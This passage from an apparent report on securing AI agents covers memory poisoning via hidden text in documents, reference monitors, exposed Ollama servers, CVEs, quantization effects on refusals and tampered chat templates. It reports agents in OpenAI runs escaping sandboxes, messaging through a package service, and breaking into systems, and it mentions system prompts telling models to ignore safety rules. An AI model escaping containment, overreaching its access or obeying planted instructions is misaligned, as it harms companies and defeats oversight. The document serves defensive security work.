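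Two of Belio's probes tried this. One targeted the agent's memory and succeeded 67%, 17% and 33% of the time at the three levels. The other targeted the files that define how the agent behaves and succeeded 25%, 25% and 50% of the time. An attempt counted as a success if the agent wrote the content. Belio didn't measure whether the agent acted on it in a later session, so the rates don't show how often a planted instruction caused harm. In MINJA, an earlier study that Belio cites, 95% of attempts to plant a false memory worked, but only 70% of attacks reached their final goal.

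None of the three controls applies to this attack. The sandbox lets the agent write in its own workspace by design. Saving a note needs no network connection. The classifier can't distinguish a hostile request to remember something for next time from a harmless one.

Suppose the concealed text in the supplier's invoice makes the assistant record a false bank account for a different supplier. The assistant delivers a correct summary and sends nothing outside the company. Weeks later, another employee asks where to send a payment, and the assistant gives the false account number. The invoice isn't part of that conversation, so a check on that day's documents would find nothing wrong. The network rules wouldn't help either, because the employee makes the payment.

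Attacks on memory have already happened outside experiments. According to Belio, Microsoft's security team confirmed in February 2026 that attackers were using web links to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, describes an earlier flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. A hostile document or website could place an instruction in the app's memory that made the app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker.

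Belio concludes that no control he tested addresses memory poisoning, but other controls might. NVIDIA's red team requires operators to block an agent from writing to configuration files, wherever they are. That would probably have stopped the probe that rewrote the agent's standing instructions, though a person would then have to make any legitimate change to those instructions.

Ordinary notes are a harder problem because an assistant that can't save them is less useful. Belio cites a study, A-MemGuard, in which language models used to inspect each note missed 66% of poisoned entries. A false account number looks harmless unless someone knows the real one. The study's own method compares the conclusions the agent would reach from different memories and flags the ones that disagree. It reportedly cut attack success from 100% to 2%, though Belio describes it as early work.

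The company could also treat saving a note as an action that needs permission, like sending a file. The position paper treats all changes to an agent's stored data this way. For instance, the company could forbid the assistant from saving anything during a task in which it has read an outside document. Enforcing this rule doesn't require judging the note's wording. But the rule would also prevent an employee from having the assistant save a supplier's new telephone number from a letter, unless a person approved the entry.

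### Treating the model as untrusted

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalises the assumption behind Belio's experiment. It argues that a system should restrict what an agent's model can do, as an operating system restricts programs, rather than rely on the model to behave well. The operator writes a policy, and a component outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every requested action against it. If the monitor blocks a prohibited action, that doesn't count as a security failure, even if an attacker has completely deceived the model.

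The monitor works only if it covers every route. In one of the paper's cases, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data out. It exempted one seemingly harmless command, which an attacker could use to leak secrets. Access must also be as narrow as the task allows, and the system should track where sensitive information goes after the agent reads it.

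The paper applies these principles to 11 real attacks on agents. In all 11, information reached a place where it didn't belong, and in about half, the agent had more access than it needed. This supports the claim that ordinary security methods are relevant, but the researchers chose the attacks and analysed them afterwards. They didn't measure how many attacks the proposed controls would have stopped, or how much useful work the controls would have blocked. Belio's experiment provides a few measurements of stopped attacks but doesn't measure blocked work.

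Some people make a reasonable case that these controls would be unnecessary if models were robust enough. Outside controls take effort to build, slow the agent down and block some legitimate tasks. PIPETTE's retrained model completed more of its users' work under attack than an agent protected by CaMeL, which restricts the agent's plan from outside. A model can also take context into account. For example, it may send the payroll file to the company's accountant but not to a supplier, a distinction that is hard to write as a general rule.

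The position paper accepts that better models reduce the number of successful attacks, but gives two reasons against relying on them alone. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model has to infer what the user would permit. Its behaviour can also change when an attacker alters the wording, and may vary between runs even when the wording stays the same. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defences support the second point. A reference monitor applies the same rule however persuasive the attack is, but this only helps if the operator has written the right rule.

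The main weakness of this approach is the difficulty of writing the right rule, which the paper lists among the unsolved problems. The permissions an agent needs depend on the task, and the task can change along the way. A rule such as "don't share sensitive data" leaves the monitor to determine which data is sensitive and who already has a right to it. If another language model makes that decision, the monitor can be deceived in the same ways as the agent.

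Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people have to make some of these decisions. In their survey of 21 agent products, 16 let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval during the task, and 14 let users write policies. None relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Wang and colleagues expect this to remain true as models improve, because even a perfect model can't know a preference the user has never stated.

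The survey is better evidence of what companies do than of what works. Companies may ask for approval because it is easy to build or because it shifts responsibility to the user. Wang and colleagues call the current arrangements broken. A single programming task can produce dozens of approval requests, and people who see that many tend to accept them without reading. An employee who has approved 30 harmless file operations might well approve a thirty-first request that sends out the payroll file. It would be more sensible to block most dangerous actions automatically and ask for approval only in unusual cases.

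Better models can also encourage companies to give agents more power. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic thinks training has reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage has grown with the agent's access. Suppose a better model cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 1% to 0.1%, and the company then gives it access to systems where a failure would cost €1 million instead of €10,000. The expected loss rises from €100 to €1,000 a year.

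Robust models and outside controls can therefore be useful together, and an operator can measure how much protection comes from each. Belio suggests testing the ordinary model first, then testing the infrastructure with a cooperative one. The gap between the two results shows how much of the protection depends on the model, although Belio describes it as the actual attack surface. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time with one company's ordinary model and 40% with a refusal-stripped copy, while at a second company the rates are 38% and 40%. The second company has a much smaller gap, but it is far more exposed today. The 40% matters to both companies because it is the success rate if an attacker gets past the model. The comparison only works if both tests use the same tools, prompts and definition of success.

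### Agents that break out of their containers

The position paper also considers an objection from the opposite direction, that outside controls will fail as agents get better at finding weaknesses in them. A refusal-stripped model that follows instructions is a fairly gentle test of a sandbox, whereas a model highly skilled at hacking could attack the sandbox itself.

Recent events make this objection somewhat stronger. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs broke out of their isolation without direction from an outside attacker. Some of the models' usual safeguards were switched off. The agents' only permitted connection to the outside world was a service that supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages between sandboxes and reach the open internet. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of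 OpenAI's research clusters.

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary virtual machines. He quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which a model specialised in cyber security repeatedly escaped from one. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many exploitable features to contain such an agent. The small virtual machines Belio recommends are probably a better barrier than his shared container, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a model with these skills.

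The position paper attributes the OpenAI incident to a failure to apply known principles. The package service could make requests that nobody had authorised, and all the agents could write to it, which gave them a channel between sandboxes. The agents also had broader access than they needed to download packages. On this view, shared services and indirect routes need as much scrutiny as the sandbox itself.

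This diagnosis is convincing for the incident, but it proves less as a general reply, because after any escape an investigator can find some principle that the designers failed to apply. A company needs to know whether it can find the gaps before the agent does. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose software. Its strongest remaining argument is that written rules are easier to examine and improve than a model's behaviour. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission closes a route without reopening another, whereas retraining a model against one attack may leave it more vulnerable to others.

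Containment can also improve. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says that researchers need to make sandboxes harder to escape, and that his group has published software and hardware designs for doing this. Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the shared message board in late May but took no action. The company responded in early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service. A better sandbox might have prevented the escape, and a quicker response could have limited it.

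Shared storage creates a risk even when each sandbox is sound. Green, quoted by Willison, points out that the agents' messages in the package service changed what other agents did. Email or shared documents, Green adds, could carry instructions between ordinary office assistants in the same way. If the company ran a second assistant that read the first one's notes, a single poisoned entry could affect both.

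Belio's experiment provides little evidence about whether his controls would contain a highly capable agent. His model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, and he gave it single prompts instead of a long time to look for a way out. A company that relies on a sandbox should therefore repeat the test whenever it installs a more capable model, because the new model may be able to exploit a weakness that the old one couldn't.

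## Exposed Ollama servers and altered model files: weaknesses that prompts do not reveal

Belio sent all his attacks to the agent as messages. An attacker who can connect directly to the serving software can use the hardware, replace the model's files or exploit a bug in the program that runs it, without having to trick the model. A test made up of prompts would miss all of this. Several security companies have measured this exposure for Ollama, the serving software that PurPaaS relies on, by searching the internet for servers that accept requests from anyone.

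### How a local server ends up on the internet

According to Ollama's documentation, the program by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its local interface requires no authentication. That is reasonable on a laptop with one user. But to share the model with a whole office, someone has to change the address setting, and the value 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama listen on every network the server is connected to. If one of these networks exposes the server to the internet without a firewall, anyone can list, use, load, copy or create models.

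*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a less obvious way to expose a server, through Docker, a program for running software in containers. Ollama's example command for Docker makes the server reachable from other machines. Docker routes these connections around the rules of ufw, a common Linux firewall, so an administrator may wrongly think they are blocked. The administrator can set Docker to accept only local connections, but before Docker 28.0.0, other computers on the same network segment could still connect.

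Some other AI programs have riskier defaults. The security company Intruder examined a million exposed services for *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) and found that many required no login. This was because, as the source code showed, many of the projects leave authentication off until the operator enables it. Some owners clearly believed that their installations were internal.

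### What the scans counted

Three scans of Ollama servers give very different totals.

| Scan | Method | Open servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2025 | Looked up servers in the search engine Shodan, then sent each a trivial question | 1,139 |
| SentinelOne and Censys, published 2026 | Scanned repeatedly over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026 | Scanned once and read the lists of models | 7,675 |

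The last two rows count hosts differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that operators have closed most of their servers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* counts every host seen during 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. Home internet connections often change address, so the count may include some machines more than once. A core of about 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, produced 76% of the observations. Rapid7 counted the servers open on one day. It also warned that exposure figures should leave out likely decoys, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*.

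Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* could find only servers that Shodan had already indexed, mostly on standard ports. Of the 1,139 servers it found, 214 responded with a working model. The others had no model running, but a stranger could still have uploaded one.

SentinelOne's most alarming result is that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which means that a model on the server can write a tool call in the right format. SentinelOne interprets this as an ability to run code and reach other systems, but Ollama only returns the call to the program that sent the request, which controls whether it runs. If the company exposed only its Ollama port, a stranger could use the model but wouldn't gain access to the document store that way. The stranger would have access to the documents if the company also exposed the chat page, where the assistant's tools are connected. A scan of model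 servers can't distinguish these two situations.

Agents are also exposed to the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 nine months earlier. These included more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, the agent in Belio's experiment. Censys did not establish how many an attacker could exploit.

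### Signs of visitors

Rapid7's scan gives the most information about what happens to an open server, because a model that a stranger loads or creates appears in the server's list of models. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 of them, the list contained markers that somebody had apparently left to record that the server accepted commands. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the owners had probably not checked their lists for months.

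These traces don't prove that anyone stole data. Rapid7 found model names containing coded paths to password files and similar targets on 55 servers, but couldn't tell from its read-only scan whether the attempts had worked. Decoy servers would tend to collect such traces, so any decoys left in the sample would inflate the 54.8%.

An operator has little time to correct a mistake. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that, on a network of decoy servers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. A company that opens a port for an afternoon's test should therefore expect someone to find it, although the decoy data do not show how often attacks on real companies succeed.

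### A flaw that refusal cannot touch

Closing the port also protects against bugs that nobody has fixed yet. CVE-2026-7482, a publicly catalogued flaw with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, affects the part of Ollama that loads model files. According to the official record, quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), versions before 0.17.1 can read beyond the memory set aside for a file. Someone without an account could use this to obtain the contents of Ollama's memory, including API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Installing version 0.17.1 or later fixes the flaw, and operators should also require a login to access the server.

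The flaw could expose company data even if the company assistant refused every harmful request and ignored every hostile instruction in a document, which would give it a 0% attack success rate in any test made of prompts. When an employee asks for a summary of the month's invoices, the text of those invoices passes through Ollama's memory, where an outsider could use the flaw to read it. The model writes nothing during the attack, so its refusals can't prevent it. Llama Guard and PIPETTE's retraining wouldn't help, since both act on what the model reads or writes. Belio's separation of tools from credentials would protect only the keys that Ollama doesn't hold.

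Operators can't rely on announcements to learn when an update fixes a security flaw. NewMaxx (2026), an independent writer, reports that Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 25 February, but the release notes didn't describe it as a security update. The flaw received its CVE number on 28 April, and the security company Cyera published the details on 5 May. For about two months, a tool that checked version numbers against the CVE catalogue would have found no entry for this flaw. Operators who installed every update promptly would have been protected from it during that time, even if they didn't know it.

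Automatic updates can also create risks. At the end of April, researchers disclosed two flaws in the updater of Ollama's Windows program that together let an attacker run code every time the user logs in. The flaws were still unpatched when The Hacker News reported on them. The Windows program accepts connections only from its own machine, but its updater regularly contacts external servers, so closing the port does not fully protect the machine.

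Attackers use flaws in AI software for purposes unrelated to harmful text. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes malware that uses its victims' hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Most of the infected servers appeared to run vulnerable versions of AI services such as Ollama and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different models. The researchers did not explain how the malware got into the Ollama servers. For LiteLLM, the likely cause was a flaw that its developers had fixed in April. No jailbreak was involved, and a model's willingness to refuse requests would not have stopped the mining.

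### Why the tested file must be the deployed file

Prompt tests have a different problem when the model tested differs slightly from the model in use, and a shared name is weak evidence that the two are the same. Rapid7 found 1,190 Ollama servers that listed "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" together, although the developers of those models have never released the weights. Cornelißen thinks these were probably small models under false names.

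Even an accurate model name can refer to several versions. Most operators run a compressed copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits each, but only 4 to 5 gigabytes at around 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. SentinelOne found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the compression formats it observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit. If a published safety test used the 16-bit version, most of these operators are running a version the test didn't cover.

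Compression rounds the model's weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, for example −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Real formats choose the step separately for each small group of weights to reduce the errors, but the remaining errors still change the raw scores from which the model picks its next word. If the word that begins a refusal leads by 7, as in the example for AutoPT's Token Control Score, a small shift won't matter. If it leads by 0.2 and rounding shifts the difference by 0.3 towards compliance, the word that begins a compliant answer will lead by 0.1. Compression is therefore most likely to change the model's behaviour on borderline requests, and it can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

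An operator can measure this by sending the same prompts to both versions. The following invented results are for 500 harmful requests.

| | Compressed version refuses | Compressed version complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 430 | 20 |
| Original complies | 8 | 42 |

The compliance rate rises from 50/500 (10%) to 62/500 (12.4%). Both versions received the same prompts, so only the 28 changed answers matter, of which 20 changed to compliance and 8 to refusal. If compression were equally likely to change an answer in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. With two separate sets of prompts, the same rise could easily be chance. The operator can also read the 20 answers to see which subjects they concern. The comparison requires settings that make the model answer the same way each time, or several runs per prompt, because otherwise random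 variation will change some answers too. The operator should also run the ordinary tasks on both versions, in case compression has made the model worse at using its tools.

The chat template sets how the serving software combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies into one text. Changing it can change the model's behaviour without altering the weights. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw, CVE-2026-65105, through which an outsider could rewrite the template on a local Ollama server. Instructions hidden in the template would then be part of every later conversation and would not be visible to the agent software. Results from tests run before the change would no longer describe the system in use.

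System prompts can have a similar effect. SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts with a standard system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety rules. It could see only the prompts that servers revealed, so the real number is probably higher. Fine-tuning goes further, as the refusal-stripped Llama in the Self-RedTeam experiments showed. An operator can load the result of such training as a small separate file, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

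### What a file hash can establish

Cisco recommends checking every model against a hash or a verified origin before running it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code, so matching hashes are very good evidence that two files are identical. A verifier who can't inspect the file would need something like AutoPT's fingerprint instead.

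The comparison has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Ollama stores the template separately from the weights, so checking only the weights would have missed the change that Cross describes. The operator should also record hashes for the system prompt, any added training and the tool descriptions. In August 2026, an unauthorised user tried to load false tool descriptions onto one of AWS's decoys. One description contained an instruction for agents to send credentials to an outside server. AWS found no agent that had used the descriptions.

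A hash check also requires a reference hash from a trustworthy source. An attacker who supplies both the file and the download page can list a hash that matches. A compressed file can't match the developer's hash for the 16-bit original, because compression changes the contents. The operator can either compress the original themselves and record the hash of the result, or trust whoever made the compressed copy. A match shows only that the file is the expected one, so a model that sends payroll files to strangers can still pass the check.

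### The company server, checked in order

Suppose the company from the running example assesses its assistant again, but leaves the prompts until last. The findings in this table are invented.

| Step | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| List every model server | An employee had rented a second server for a test and left it running | The assessment now covers two servers |
| Check access from outside | The office server doesn't answer, but the rented one shows its list of models | The company takes the rented server offline |
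| Check software versions | The office server runs an Ollama version older than 0.17.1 | The company updates it and replaces any keys it held |
| Compare file hashes | The office server's weights match, but its chat template doesn't | The company finds out who changed it and restores the approved one |
| Send prompts | The usual 50 attacked tasks and 40 ordinary ones | The rates describe the approved files |

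If the company had started by testing prompts, it would have measured an attack success rate for the altered template and then had to repeat the work. It would also have learned nothing about the rented server, because it would have tested only the assistant that everyone knew about.

The outside check has to be run from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection, and the company should check only servers it is responsible for. Cornelißen warns that it isn't enough if the server doesn't respond, since it may still be reachable through another port, an IPv6 address or a tunnel. A list without unknown models doesn't prove that no outsider has had access either, because a visitor can delete entries.

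If the rented server's list contains a model that nobody at the company can explain, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised, so deleting the model isn't enough. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the server, saving the logs and the model list, changing every password and key the server could read, and then rebuilding it. If the server was signed in to Ollama's paid cloud service, the company should check that account too, since a stranger could have run up charges. Where personal data may be affected, European law can require the company to report the breach within 72 hours of learning of it.

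### Dividing the work between red and blue agents

A red agent can automate most of the external testing: finding the company's servers, identifying their software, comparing versions with lists of known flaws, and later generating the prompts. Attackers appear to do some of this already. AWS watched an intruder find a credential tool on a decoy, try the credentials within 10 seconds, and then carry out 94 actions in under 13 minutes without a syntax error. AWS believes with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. The network should restrict the company's red agent to a fixed list of addresses, so that a mistake doesn't send it to someone else's server.

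A blue agent can use its internal access to check what the red agent reports from outside. It can read the address settings and the Docker configuration, calculate the hashes, search the logs for unknown visitors, and ask the red agent to retest after a repair. An ordinary script can compare the hashes without the risk that a language model misreads them. A person still has to confirm which servers belong to the company and whether anyone approved a changed template.

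AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, automates part of this inspection. It identifies AI programs on a network and checks them for known flaws, so it complements tools such as garak that send prompts to the model. Because it relies on published flaws, it can miss those not yet published, as the two-month delay over CVE-2026-7482 illustrates. It also can't determine which chat template was approved by the company running the model, so that company has to keep its own record of files and settings.

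Assessment tools need the same protection as the servers they examine. If a scanner's web interface has no login, anyone who can reach it may be able to read a list of the company's unfixed security flaws or start new scans from inside the company's network. The company should keep such a tool off the internet, require a login, and add it to the list of servers to check.
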